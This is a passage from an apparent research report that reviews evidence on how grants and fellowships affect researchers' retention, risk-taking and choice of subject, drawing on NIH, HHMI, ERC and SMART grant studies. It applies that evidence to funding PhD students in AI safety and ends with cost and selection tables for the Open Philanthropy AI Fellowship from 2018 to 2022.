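The largest effect in the table is the fall in the number of people who never applied again, and whether people reapply also appears to matter in the Netherlands. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared Dutch early-career researchers just above and just below a funding threshold, and found that the winners later received more than twice as much research funding. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* attributes such a gap partly to winners having more resources for writing applications and partly to losers giving up.

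More funding does not always bring better research. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that British winners later received more research income than non-winners, but their other academic results were no different overall. Among women, however, winners increased their citations and influence compared with non-winners. In Russia, *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that winners in medicine showed no gain in articles or citations over rejected applicants. When its author added studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark, a small gain appeared, which the author attributed to winners having published more to begin with.

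If rejection makes people give up, a near-miss comparison overstates what an award adds, because it compares winning with losing rather than with having no programme. Suppose half of applicants would have stayed in the field without the programme, but winning raises that share to 55 percent and losing lowers it to 45 percent. The comparison would show a ten-point effect, although the award added only five points. If the programme rejected four applicants for every one it funded, and the same five-point drop applied to everyone it rejected, it would drive four people out of the field for every one it kept.

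That is an extreme case, since someone with little chance of winning may be less discouraged by a rejection. But it is a reason for anyone running a near-miss study of AI safety applicants to ask what rejected applicants expected before they applied.

### Near-miss applicants who stayed

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, found that rejection can also precede better work. They studied R01 applications from 1990 to 2005 by scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years, keeping only the 561 narrow winners and 623 near-miss applicants who scored within five points of the cutoff on an adjusted scale. Before the award, the two groups were alike on all 11 characteristics the researchers checked, including publications, citations and institution. The winners then received an average of $1.3 million over five years.

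Among those who remained active at the NIH, near-miss applicants and winners published about the same number of papers per person over the next ten years. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of the near-miss applicants' papers were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners' papers. A regression discontinuity estimate put the near-miss applicants' advantage at 6.1 percentage points over ten years. The evidence for that figure is only moderately strong, because a gap at least that large would appear about 4 percent of the time if a near miss made no difference.

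These figures exclude people who stopped applying to the NIH, who were more common among near-miss applicants. A year after the decision, the share still active was 11.2 percentage points lower among near-miss applicants than among winners. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH's records over ten years by an estimated 12.6 percentage points, based on a regression discontinuity analysis. If the weaker researchers were the ones who left, the average for those who remained would rise even if no one improved.

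To check this, Wang and colleagues removed enough winners that both groups had lost the same share of people. They chose winners who had published many papers but few highly cited ones, which should make the remaining winners look better than ordinary departures would. Near-miss applicants still had about 17 percent higher odds of a highly cited paper. The check assumes that anyone who carried on after losing would also have carried on after winning, which seems reasonable for most people. The result makes it unlikely that departures explain the whole advantage. But after the same removal, the regression discontinuity estimate no longer showed a clear difference in the number of highly cited papers per person.

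A funder also has to count the people who left. Suppose that 90 of 100 winners stay active, compared with 78 of 100 near-miss applicants, and each person who stays publishes ten papers. At the rates for the first five years, the winners would produce about 120 highly cited papers and the near-miss applicants about 126. A funder who mainly wants important papers might see little harm in the rejections, but one trying to build up a small field would have 12 fewer active researchers.

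Some of the people who disappeared from the NIH's records may have stayed in science by finding other funders or joining companies. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis using scientists who were still publishing, whether or not they applied to the NIH, and reached the same conclusions.

### Choice of subject

Most of these studies do not measure whether scientists change subject. A cancer researcher who wins an R01 counts as a success whether they stay in cancer research or move to ageing. Jacob and Lefgren counted papers on any subject, and Blume-Kohout and Adhikari examined whether graduates took research jobs but not what they worked on.

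Wang and colleagues tested whether near-miss applicants had done better because they turned to newer ideas, shifted their research, changed institution or found stronger collaborators. None of these explained the advantage, even in combination. They found only suggestive evidence that near-miss applicants tended to publish in popular areas. If that tendency is real, missing out on a grant may push some researchers towards popular subjects.

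A programme that trained people as well as paying them provides stronger evidence of redirection. Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019), in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, followed 3,075 medical graduates who applied for research training at the NIH during the Vietnam War, when a place also counted as military service. Those who took part were twice as likely to choose a research-focused post as applicants who passed an initial screening but were not selected. The training also shifted their research lastingly towards work that connects the laboratory with the treatment of patients. The comparison is not randomised, and the NIH may have chosen the keenest applicants. Still, physicians had an unusually strong reason to apply that had nothing to do with science, and many stayed in research afterwards. This is somewhat encouraging for a safety funder worried about applicants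 who mainly want the stipend, provided that the programme includes close work with researchers in the field.

### Machine learning and the pull of industry

AI companies pay machine learning PhDs far more than universities do, and some of the company jobs are in safety research. Counting later grants, as in the NIH measure, is therefore a poor way to track careers in safety. It would count a fellow who became a professor of computer vision as a success, but could count one who joined a company's interpretability team as a dropout, because that fellow might never apply for another grant.

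The size of the retention effects probably won't carry over to machine learning either. An unsuccessful F32 applicant could often take a similar post on a mentor's grant, while a machine learning graduate who misses an award may have a much better-paid offer outside safety. A rejection could therefore drive more people out of the field than it does in biomedicine, or salaries could matter so much that the award makes little difference. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that PhDs who leave science disproportionately work at large, high-wage organisations, but they did not test whether pay drew the near-miss applicants away.

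The link between one award and the next is more likely to apply to safety researchers at universities or nonprofits, who depend on grants. An early award gives them time to prepare the next application and lets them show that someone has already backed them. The concern about supervision should also apply in machine learning, at least where advisers depend on students to carry out grant-funded projects. An adviser with a deadline on a computer vision grant has more reason to spend time with the student working on it than with a safety fellow whose stipend comes from elsewhere.

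## Whether flexible funding makes researchers take more risks

Some NSF fellows said that the award let them try riskier work, but fellows' publication records showed little sign of it. The strongest evidence that flexible funding makes researchers take more risks comes from a study of established biomedical scientists. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, with similar scientists on standard NIH grants.

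### The Hughes contract

A standard NIH grant pays for a specific project over a few years, and reviewers look at the results when the scientist applies to renew it. The Hughes institute appoints scientists rather than funding specific projects. When the scientists in the study joined in the 1990s, appointments lasted five years, and investigators could switch to another line of work without a new application. Those whose appointments ended received two more years of reduced support. In 2017 the institute lengthened the term to seven years so that researchers could take more risks, Nature reported.

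The argument for this design depends on when a funder checks for success. Suppose a scientist can use an established method, which works 60 percent of the time, or try a new one. The new method is equally likely to be good, working 90 percent of the time, or bad, working 10 percent of the time. The scientist can find out which after one period of work.

In that first period the new method succeeds 50 percent of the time on average, so a scientist who needs early results should choose the established method. But a scientist who tries the new method can keep it if it is good and return to the established one if it isn't, which gives a 75 percent chance of success in the second period. A funder who ignores the first result and rewards the second gives the scientist a reason to try the new method.

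The contract has to reward later success as well as forgive early failure. If it only forgave failure, a scientist could just as well do nothing. The scientist also "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished," as Azoulay told MIT News in 2009.

### More hits and more flops

The study compared 73 scientists who won Hughes appointments between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes from foundations such as Pew and Searle and mostly relied on NIH money. The researchers gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier careers resembled those of the Hughes investigators, and compared how each group's work changed over time.

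Azoulay and colleagues estimated that a Hughes appointment increased a scientist's output by 39 percent and the number of papers in the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. It also increased the number of flops by 35 percent. They defined a flop as a paper that drew fewer citations than the scientist's least cited paper from before the appointment, after allowing for the papers' ages.

The flops matter because a rise in hits could also come from better science. Suppose the quality of a group's papers follows a bell curve, and call the best 5 percent hits and the worst 5 percent flops. If extra money improves every paper by 0.27 standard deviations, hits rise to 8.5 percent of papers and flops fall to 2.8 percent. If the scientists instead take more risks, and the spread grows by a fifth while the average stays the same, hits and flops both rise to 8.5 percent.

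The Hughes results fall between these two cases. Output grew by 39 percent and flops by 35 percent, so flops remained about the same share of a scientist's papers. Hits became a much larger share. The increase in flops alone is therefore weaker evidence of risk-taking than it first appears. The investigators probably did better work on average, perhaps because they had more money, and also took enough risks to keep the share of flops from falling.

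The US National Library of Medicine labels biomedical papers with keywords from a standard list, which grows as new subjects appear. Azoulay and colleagues also looked at these keywords, treating newer ones and unusual combinations as signs of novelty. Papers by Hughes investigators had newer keywords than those of the comparison group, and the investigators were more likely to change research direction after their appointment.

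The comparison can't show which part of the contract was responsible, because Hughes funding was larger as well as longer and freer, and it was very prestigious. The institute may also have picked people who were about to do something bold, which their earlier publications would not reveal.

### Whether standard grants punish risk

The Hughes argument assumes that scientists on ordinary grants have reason to fear failure. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, tested this assumption with 103,164 funding cycles of the NIH's main research grants between 1980 and 2015. They used the papers from one cycle to judge how risky the work had been and checked whether the NIH renewed the grant. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth, after adjusting for features of the investigator, institution and grant.

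| Sign of risk-taking | Difference in renewal rate (points) | Relative fall (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Results at the extremes, either very successful or failures | −9.5 | 20.5 |
| Papers that displaced earlier work | −11.1 | 24.4 |
| A move away from the investigator's previous research | −6.9 | 15.2 |
| Subjects far from what others in the field were studying | −4.0 | 9.5 |

The penalty was larger for new investigators, who have the most to lose from a failed renewal. Some scientists may not have tried to renew, and reviewers may have been right to reject some of those who did. The researchers still suspect that the penalty is too large, partly because patents cited papers from risky renewed grants more often than papers from safer ones.

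Novel work, by contrast, had higher renewal rates in the same data. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore warn against treating novelty as a measure of risk. In machine learning, running a standard test on a newly released model is novel but will probably produce a paper. Retrying an experiment that has already failed twice is risky, even though it isn't new.

### The European Research Council

The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's main funder of basic research, set out in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" work. Its grants resemble Hughes appointments in length and freedom. They last five years, average about €2 million, and let researchers propose their own topics and choose their own teams. *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025) examines whether the council picks adventurous researchers and whether its money makes them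 more adventurous. A 2022 version was titled *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*. The newer title is more accurate because the paper measures novelty.

Their measure uses each paper's reference list. A paper is novel if it cites two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and it scores higher if those journals belong to distant areas of research. The researchers counted a paper as highly novel if it scored in the top 1 percent for its field and year. They recorded whether each applicant had published at least one such paper in the five years before applying, and whether they did in the five years after. About 14 percent of applicants had published one before applying.

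Earlier work with large samples gives a reason to connect this measure with risk. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to become very highly cited, but also more likely to be among the least cited. They took longer to gain recognition and tended to appear in less prestigious journals.

The council was less likely to fund applicants with a highly novel paper. In the 2022 version, the estimates imply that an applicant with a 10 percent chance of a grant would have about a 7 percent chance with such a paper, all else being equal. The penalty was larger for early-career applicants, though the 2025 version finds that those at top institutions did not face it. The researchers could see applicants' publications but not their proposals, so they couldn't tell whether the panels had objected to the novelty itself.

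*Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews a study that found a similar pattern at another funder, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private foundation in Denmark. Reviewers working alone gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win funding than conventional ones with the same average score. The average success rate was 21.4 percent. A committee that discusses applicants until it agrees may therefore turn away the people who would make the most use of a flexible award.

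### What ERC money changed

Veugelers and colleagues estimated the effect of winning by comparing the change in the novelty of grantees' work with the change among unsuccessful applicants. They found no significant effect for established scientists. But early-career grantees, who had finished their doctorates two to twelve years earlier, became more likely to publish highly novel work than applicants rejected at the final stage.

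More than half of that difference came from a decline among rejected applicants. For an early-career researcher with a 14 percent chance of publishing a highly novel paper over five years, the 2022 estimates imply that a grant would raise the chance to about 17 percent and a final-stage rejection would lower it to about 11 percent. The researchers cautiously suggest that rejected applicants learned that novelty is not rewarded. Many had reason to adjust, since about 37 percent of unsuccessful applicants for starting grants applied again.

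As with the NIH and Dutch grants, part of the gap may exist because losing discouraged the rejected applicants. If so, the grant raised its winners' chances by only three of the six points. But the rejected applicants might have become more cautious anyway as they looked for permanent jobs. In that case, the grant protected its winners from the same pressure and accounts for all six points. The study can't separate these possibilities.

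The result is also fragile. It disappeared when the top 5 percent of papers counted as novel instead of the top 1 percent, and when novelty was measured by rare journal combinations rather than entirely new ones. It held in the physical sciences and engineering but was not significant in the life sciences, where the Hughes investigators work. An early-career ERC grant may encourage a few people to attempt very unusual work, but there is little evidence of a broader shift.

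### Why the answers differ

The results of the Hughes and ERC studies partly conflict because the studies measure different things. A cell biologist who takes up a newly discovered protein will probably use new keywords while citing the same journals as before. The Hughes study would detect a change of direction that the ERC study might miss. The ERC study also measures only whether someone published one extremely novel paper, so it would miss a general increase in ambition.

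The follow-up period may also explain some of the gap. The ERC team looked at publications in the five years after each application, but the grants last five years and novel work can be slow to publish.

The funding also differs, because an ERC applicant submits a project for a panel to approve, while Hughes selects a person and may renew the appointment. A scientist who hopes a major discovery will earn a renewal has more reason to take risks than one whose grant will end regardless. Hughes may also have been better at finding people who wanted to take risks, in which case the two studies' results differ because of whom the funders chose rather than how the funding affected researchers.

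Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to isolate the effects of a grant's length and size by offering hypothetical grants to 4,175 US professors. They randomly varied the length from two to ten years and the size from $100,000 to $2 million. The professors could spend the money on any research. They chose the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five, and 53 percent included riskier projects in their two choices.

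Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if the professors had tenure (a permanent post). Extending a grant from three years to five raised the share choosing riskier projects by about five percentage points more among tenured professors than among the rest. Both groups put less emphasis on speed with longer grants. Larger grants led professors to expand existing projects rather than start in new directions.

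Changing a grant's length or size by 15 to 30 percent, which Myers and Tham consider realistic, moved the share of researchers choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. They concluded that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects how winners behave.

People may not act as they predict in a survey, and only about 3 percent of the invited professors completed this one. But random assignment removes a problem in both the Hughes and ERC studies, because professors who saw long grants were no more adventurous to begin with than those who saw short ones. The results also fit the Hughes findings fairly well, because the Hughes investigators were leading scientists with secure posts or likely to get them, and such people responded to longer grants in the survey.

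### From established scientists to PhD students

A PhD fellowship copies some parts of the Hughes contract but leaves out most of the security around it.

| Feature | Hughes appointment | Student fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years, later seven, with possible renewal | Three to five years, usually without renewal |
| Choice of topic | The investigator decides | The student decides if funding is flexible, usually with an adviser's agreement |
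| Resources | Money for a laboratory | A stipend and often tuition |
| Early failure | Funding continues for the term | The stipend normally continues, but a thin record may hurt job prospects |
| Position at the end | Usually a secure academic post | A search for a first job |

A flexible fellowship is most like a Hughes appointment in that it funds a person and continues when an experiment fails. But in the two-method example, an employer judges the student soon after the first period, even though the fellowship may pay for both.

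Untenured professors are in a similar position, and longer grants did not make them more willing to take risks in the survey by Myers and Tham, who suggest that performance reviews may come too soon for a few more years of funding to matter. Franzoni and Veugelers cite research showing that academics move further from their earlier work and produce more novel papers after they get tenure. A fellowship can't provide the security of tenure to someone who needs a job in two years.

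Early-career ERC grantees are a more encouraging comparison because, like students, they lacked job security, and they showed some increase in highly novel work. But they already had doctorates, and their grants of up to €1.5 million could pay for a research team. A large grant may also help a junior researcher win a permanent post, while a student fellowship only improves the chances of a first job.

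Students do have some advantages over established scientists in taking risks. Franzoni and Veugelers describe evidence of a "pivot penalty", in which a researcher's work has less impact the further it moves from their previous research. A first-year student has little previous research to move away from. Machine learning experiments can also take weeks rather than the months or years common in biology, so a student may have time to try something unusual, fail and still write a thesis on a less risky topic. Failure should do the least harm early in the degree, which is a reason to award flexible fellowships in the first or second year.

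Money after graduation might encourage risk-taking more than a longer fellowship would. A funder could promise another year of research funding to students whose reasonable projects had failed. This would delay their job search and be closer to the two years of support that Hughes gave departing investigators. None of these studies tested such an offer with students, so we can only guess at its effect.

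### Risk-taking and the choice of subject

Even if a fellowship makes students more willing to take risks, those who are free to choose their topics can leave safety research as well as enter it. The Hughes investigators moved towards newer topics in biomedicine, but the institute had not asked them to all work on the same problem.

Flexible funding can encourage exploration without adding to safety research. Suppose a programme has 200 fellows, ten of whom already work on safety, and the flexibility leads one in ten fellows in each group to change subject. Then 19 fellows leave other areas and one leaves safety. If only one of the 19 moves into safety, the number of fellows working on it is still ten.

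Flexible funding would move more students toward safety research if many already wanted to work on it but held back because it seemed too risky for their careers. The funding would remove that obstacle, and most fellows who changed subject would switch to safety. A funder who lets fellows choose their own topics, as the foundation Open Philanthropy did with its AI fellowship, depends on having such students among the applicants. Students who have never considered safety, or who prefer another subject, would need some other reason to choose it.

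## Paying people to change subject: grant calls, field scholarships and federal priorities

Governments have long used grant calls and scholarships to pay people to work on particular subjects, and economists have estimated how many people switched subjects as a result. These estimates are the most direct evidence on whether money changes what people study, though none of them concern AI safety.

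### The price of moving a biomedical scientist

Most scientists who apply to the NIH choose their own subject and enter an open competition. The NIH also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for research on particular subjects. A scientist who answers one of these calls may have to work on something less familiar in return for a chance at the money. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used the calls to estimate how much funding it takes to change a scientist's direction. (This is the same Myers who later surveyed professors with Tham.)

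NIH staff told Myers that they use the calls to fund areas of science in which the agency has no active grants. Members of Congress also ask for research on particular diseases, but even then a call rarely covers a single topic. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, for example, the NIH asked for work on a Zika vaccine in a call that also covered other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria.

To measure how far a call lay from a scientist's own work, Myers compared the text of the call with the scientist's earlier papers. The National Library of Medicine uses the same algorithm to find related articles. It gives every topic in a document a weight:

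weight = strength of the topic in the document × √(1 ÷ frequency of the topic in all documents)

A topic's strength depends on how often the document mentions it. To compare two documents, the algorithm multiplies each topic's weight in one by its weight in the other and adds up the results:

similarity = sum over all topics of (weight in document A × weight in document B)

Sharing a rare topic therefore raises the similarity score more than sharing a common one. If dengue is a quarter as common as vaccines in the literature, it has twice the weight in each document at the same topic strength, so sharing it adds four times as much to the score.

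Myers measured distance by how closely NIH applicants' new proposals resembled their earlier papers, and expressed it in standard deviations. One standard deviation is a small move, which a virologist could make without leaving virology. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, Myers's example of an average next project is a monkey study of a vaccine against SIV, a relative of HIV. A project one standard deviation closer than average to the Zika work would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, and one a standard deviation further away would be a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

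Myers then examined about 20 million pairs of one scientist and one call to see who applied. About one in every 1,800 pairs resulted in an application. Myers modeled the chance of applying based on the scientist's similarity to the call, the total money on offer and the number of rivals the scientist could expect.

A call with a larger budget attracts more applicants, and this competition makes it less attractive than its budget suggests. Nobody recorded how many rivals each scientist expected, so Myers predicted every scientist's chance of applying to a call and used the sum of these chances as the expected competition. Adjusting for this competition raised the estimated effect of money by about 70 percent.

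Similarity still mattered far more than money. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity to a call added about 17.5 applications per 10,000 pairs, while the same increase in money added about 4.1. In other versions of the model that used the same scale, similarity mattered three to six times as much as money.

Marginal Revolution's blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, which puts this in dollars. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies initial funding of about $333,000 a year.

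The fourfold increase refers to expected funding, which is the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it. A virologist who could apply for $333,000 a year to run the dengue trial, with a 20 percent chance of winning, has expected funding of about $67,000 a year. To make the SIV study equally attractive, a funder would have to raise its expected funding to about $267,000 a year. It could offer $1.33 million a year at the same odds, or keep the award at $333,000 and raise the chance of winning to 80 percent. A fellowship programme is unlikely to quadruple its stipend, but it might offer much better odds than a general competition.

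Among NIH awards made in the same research area and period, those from targeted calls were only about 9 percent larger in their first year than those from open competitions, far below a fourfold premium. The calls probably attract mainly scientists who were already close to the subject.

The price may be high partly because the NIH issues calls for areas that scientists tend to avoid. They may then want extra money even for a topic close to their earlier work. Biomedical research is also expensive to redirect, because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. A machine learning researcher who moves from computer vision to interpretability can keep much of the same hardware, code and mathematics, but would still have to learn a new literature and give up some of the advantage of being known in the old field.

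The extra $1 million in grant money would pay for staff and experiments rather than the scientist's living costs, and the funder would get research in return. Myers found that these grants attract scientists who are more productive, which may more than offset the additional cost of targeted research. The $1 million estimate covers the decision to apply for one project, not a lasting change in career.

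### Scholarships for choosing science

Between 2006 and 2011, the US government ran a scholarship for low-income undergraduates called the National SMART Grant. It paid up to $4,000 a year in the third and fourth years of college to students who took science, technology, engineering, mathematics or certain foreign languages. Students also needed a B average. Eligible students received the money automatically, without a separate application.

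The rules suited a near-miss comparison. A federal formula used family finances to decide who counted as low-income, and its strict cutoff changed from year to year, so families could hardly aim for it. Evans made this comparison at 13 public universities in Ohio (*SMART Money*, 2013). Denning and Turley did so at public universities in Texas, and also studied Brigham Young University, a private university in Utah (*Was That SMART?*, 2017). Blume-Kohout and Scott compared the results (*Incentivizing STEM participation*, 2022).

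| Students | Effect on choosing an eligible subject (points) | Effect on completing an eligible degree |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, third year | +3.2 | No overall effect |
| Brigham Young | +10.2 | +6.6 points, marginally significant |
| Ohio, first year | −0.6 (95 percent range −1.8 to 0.5) | Not measured |
| Ohio, third year | +0.1 (95 percent range −2.4 to 2.5) | Not measured |

The Ohio figures come from Evans's linear model with a full set of controls. When Evans looked only at third-year students close to the cutoff, the estimate was −2.9 points, with a wide range from −7.9 to 2.2. Evans also tested whether the grant kept existing science students in science, but that estimate was too imprecise to be useful.

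The Ohio and Texas results may differ less than they seem to. An effect of one or two points would fall within the main Ohio range and probably fit the Texas data too, since that estimate is also uncertain. The Brigham Young result is harder to reconcile with Ohio's. Evans warned that students at private universities might respond differently. Perhaps more of the Brigham Young students also knew about the grant or had taken the courses they needed to switch, but nobody has tested these explanations.

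In Texas, the grant had no overall effect on degrees. Some students may have declared an eligible subject in their third year and later left it. A funder that checks a fellow's topic only at the start could likewise count fellows who soon return to their old subject.

Evans suggested several reasons why the money had so little effect in Ohio. A third-year student who hasn't taken the introductory science courses may need one or two extra terms to catch up, which would use up much of the grant. It's also possible that few students knew about the offer. In a national survey, only 5 percent of low-income students in their third and fourth years said they were familiar with it, though the share may have been higher among those who qualified.

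The grant was also small compared with what science graduates could already expect to earn. Graduates with science degrees earned about $66,750 a year in mid-career, against $55,333 for other graduates, so the full $8,000 equaled about eight months of the difference. Part of that difference comes from students' ability rather than their subject. But students who had turned down science despite the pay were unlikely to change their minds for a few thousand dollars more. A safety fellowship would face the same problem if it tried to attract students who expect much higher salaries elsewhere in AI.

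Most of the money went to students who would have studied science anyway. About 20 percent of Ohio's third-year students were in eligible subjects. If the offer of a grant attracts another three students out of every 100, the government awards 23 grants for every three students who change subject, or nearly eight grants per change.

Evans estimated that the programme, which cost $610 million over its first three years, cost $72,827 for each additional science degree. This estimate uses the largest effect in the range for students near the cutoff, 2.15 points, and assumes that all the extra students graduated. Applying the Texas estimate of 3.2 points to the same national figures gives about $49,000 for each extra student in an eligible subject, though some of these students may not have graduated.

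### Whether the extra science students stayed

Blume-Kohout and Scott used a 2015 national survey to look at what happened after graduation. The survey did not record who had received a SMART grant, so they examined graduates who had received some kind of grant or scholarship and whose parents had no bachelor's degree, since many of these students would have qualified. They compared changes in this group over time with changes among other graduates.

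| Outcome (percent) | Likely to qualify, before the programme | Likely to qualify, during it | Comparison group, before | Comparison group, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took an eligible science subject | 18.2 | 20.3 | 22.0 | 20.9 |
| Share of those science graduates in scientific jobs | 54.2 | 44.6 | 44.5 | 48.8 |
| Science degree and scientific job | 9.9 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 10.2 |

These are raw figures, and the last row is calculated from the other two. After adjusting for other differences, Blume-Kohout and Scott estimated that the programme raised the share of the target group taking science by about 7 percentage points. But the lower share of science graduates who went into scientific work almost entirely cancelled out the gain.

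The grant may have attracted students who were less interested in science and left it when the payments stopped. Or they may never have planned to take the jobs that were counted. The life sciences were the most common subject among grant recipients, and many life science graduates go into health care, which the main measure excluded. A safety programme that counted only jobs with "safety" in the title could have a similar problem.

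By contrast, many of the physicians who joined NIH research training during the Vietnam War stayed in research. They worked with researchers, while SMART students received money and continued their ordinary courses. Close contact with a field may do more to keep people in it than the payment that first brought them there.

### Money without a subject attached

Students sometimes move into science when a funder leaves the choice of subject to them. *The Price of STEM Success* (2021) reports a randomised experiment at ten Wisconsin colleges and universities that tested grants based on financial need, not subject. The grants greatly increased the chance that students would stay in science or switch to it by their third year. They did not change the chance of staying in college, so they must have changed which subjects students chose.

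Walker studied a Michigan State University programme that replaced loans with grants for students below the federal poverty line, and found that recipients were less likely to remain in science. With less debt to repay, they may have felt freer to choose a subject that led to lower-paid work.

Both results are plausible if flexible money lets students study what they prefer. Students in Wisconsin may have wanted to study science but needed paid work that left too little time for it. Some at Michigan State may have been studying science mainly for the income they would need later.

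### Training more people in a field

Grant calls and field scholarships can enlarge one subject by drawing people from others. A government can also enlarge a field without anyone having to change subject, by paying for PhD places that would not otherwise exist. *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much federal support adds to the number of PhDs.

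One dataset covers nearly everyone who had earned a US PhD in science, technology, engineering or mathematics since 1950. It includes who supported their training and how many worked in areas of strategic importance, including AI, quantum information technology and biotechnology. The federal government was by far the largest supporter.

Because agencies may spend more on fields that are already growing, Shvadron and colleagues used differences in support between agencies and over time. If one agency starts paying for more students while another's support stays flat, the number of PhDs should rise more where students depend on the first agency. A larger rise there is good evidence that funding has an effect, unless the agency expanded its support because it expected more students in its fields anyway.

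The results suggest that each additional government-funded trainee leads to roughly one additional PhD. Universities therefore do not seem to use the federal money to replace their own spending, since the total would then have grown by less.

A fellowship frees assistantship money, so the university can train an extra student, who may never have applied for the award. A comparison of winners and runners-up would not count that student. This is consistent with the small effect on PhD completion that Graddy-Reed and colleagues found among NSF fellows.

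The subject of that extra PhD matters a great deal to a safety funder. If ten students who already planned to work on safety win fellowships, their departments may be able to take on ten more students. Those students will work on whatever their advisers have money for, which could be computer vision or robotics. The funder would then have added ten PhDs to machine learning but none to safety.

The one-for-one estimate also doesn't show what the extra graduates would otherwise have studied. An agency might fund 100 more AI students, of whom 60 would not otherwise have done a PhD and 40 would have done one in statistics. If nobody takes the places left in statistics, AI gains 100 PhDs, but the country gains only 60. A comparison between the two fields would show a relative gain of 140 for AI, which exaggerates its growth. Shvadron and colleagues count AI graduates separately, but their estimate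 is for government-funded trainees in general, so it can't show how much of the growth in AI comes from neighbouring fields. The NSF's shift towards AI in 2025 can't show this either, because the agency chose among people who had already applied.

Federal support may also shrink. Long (2026), in *Don't Push STEM Talent Out*, reports that the Trump administration proposed significant cuts to major science agencies for the 2027 fiscal year. If the one-for-one relationship also holds for cuts, they would lead to fewer PhDs, and students who lost a federal place would have fewer alternatives. A private fellowship would then be more likely to determine whether someone could do a PhD at all, so it would affect its winners more than the NSF award did in the past.

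### Whether students are cheaper to move

An established scientist who changes subject loses some of the value of years of training, contacts and equipment. A student has less to lose, so a funder might expect to redirect more students than scientists for the same money. At first sight, the estimates fit this. Getting a biomedical scientist to switch to a closely related topic costs an extra $1 million a year, while the SMART programme may have moved undergraduates into science for $49,000 to $73,000 each. A student who switched from business to biology also made a much bigger change than a virologist who took up a different virus.

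However, Myers's figure is for a typical scientist, while the SMART figures are for the few students who were easiest to persuade and include the cost of paying everyone else. The price for a typical undergraduate must be higher than the grant on offer, because even at Brigham Young most students did not change subject. Some scientists are probably so close to changing direction that a modest grant would be enough.

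The lower price also pays for fewer scientists if students leave the field. If one in ten of the extra science students took a scientific job, the $49,000 cost per student would become $490,000 per additional scientist. That would still be cheaper than several years of Myers's $1 million, but the research grant also pays for experiments.

The undergraduate grants offer some further support for acting early. Wisconsin students received help before their third year and moved towards science, while Ohio students could not collect the money until their third year and showed no clear response. But the Wisconsin grants had no conditions, and the colleges were different, so timing may not explain the difference. First-year students in Ohio did not respond to the promise of a later grant, perhaps because few had heard of it.

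In Myers's NIH data, new investigators submitted 19.5 percent of applications to targeted calls, compared with 25.9 percent of those to open competitions. The opposite might be expected if people were easier to redirect earlier in their careers. But new investigators have usually finished a doctorate, and often a postdoc, so they have already specialised. They may also be especially reluctant to start again in an unfamiliar area while trying to build an independent reputation.

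Shvadron and colleagues' results don't help much here, because they concern how many people train rather than how much it costs to change their subject. The three cases together make it plausible that students are cheaper to redirect, but they don't show how much it would cost to redirect a PhD student. A first-year student in machine learning probably resembles an undergraduate more than an NIH scientist, since the methods are general and the student may not have chosen a project. By the third or fourth year, the student has papers in one area and an adviser who works on it, and is likely to be harder to redirect.

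A funder could test whether it costs less to redirect students earlier in the PhD by offering the same topic-restricted award to randomly selected first-year and third-year students who had not planned to work on the topic. If it does, a larger share of the first-years should take the award and change their research. The funder would also need to follow both groups after the money ended, because the students who were easiest to attract might also be the first to leave the topic.

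## The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship, 2018 to 2022

From 2018 to 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supported machine learning students through their PhDs in the hope that they would improve the long-run effects of AI. It looked for strong students who took those effects seriously and let them decide what to work on, whereas the NIH's targeted calls and the SMART grants tied money to narrow subjects.

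### Classes and costs

Open Philanthropy announced a new class each spring. The figures below come from the grant announcement for each class, published under the title *Open Phil AI Fellowship*.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Total award | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
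| 2021 | 397 | 4 (5 named) | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | not given | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |
| All | | 40 (41 named) | $8,710,000 | $218,000 |

The uncertainty about the number of fellows comes from the 2021 class. Open Philanthropy gives its size as four but profiles five people. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists five fellows and $1.3 million for that year in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. That is $300,000 more than Open Philanthropy's figure, or roughly the cost of one fellow, so Open Philanthropy may have added someone late and updated only part of its announcement.

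The two organisations also disagree about the amount for 2018, which Good Ventures lists as $1,135,000. By Good Ventures' figures, the whole programme cost about $8.9 million. All the amounts are estimates, because Open Philanthropy had to guess future tuition fees and exchange rates.

The programme was very selective. Even in 2019, the least competitive year with published numbers, fewer than one applicant in 20 won a fellowship. In 2021, about one in 79 did, counting all five fellows.

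### What fellows received

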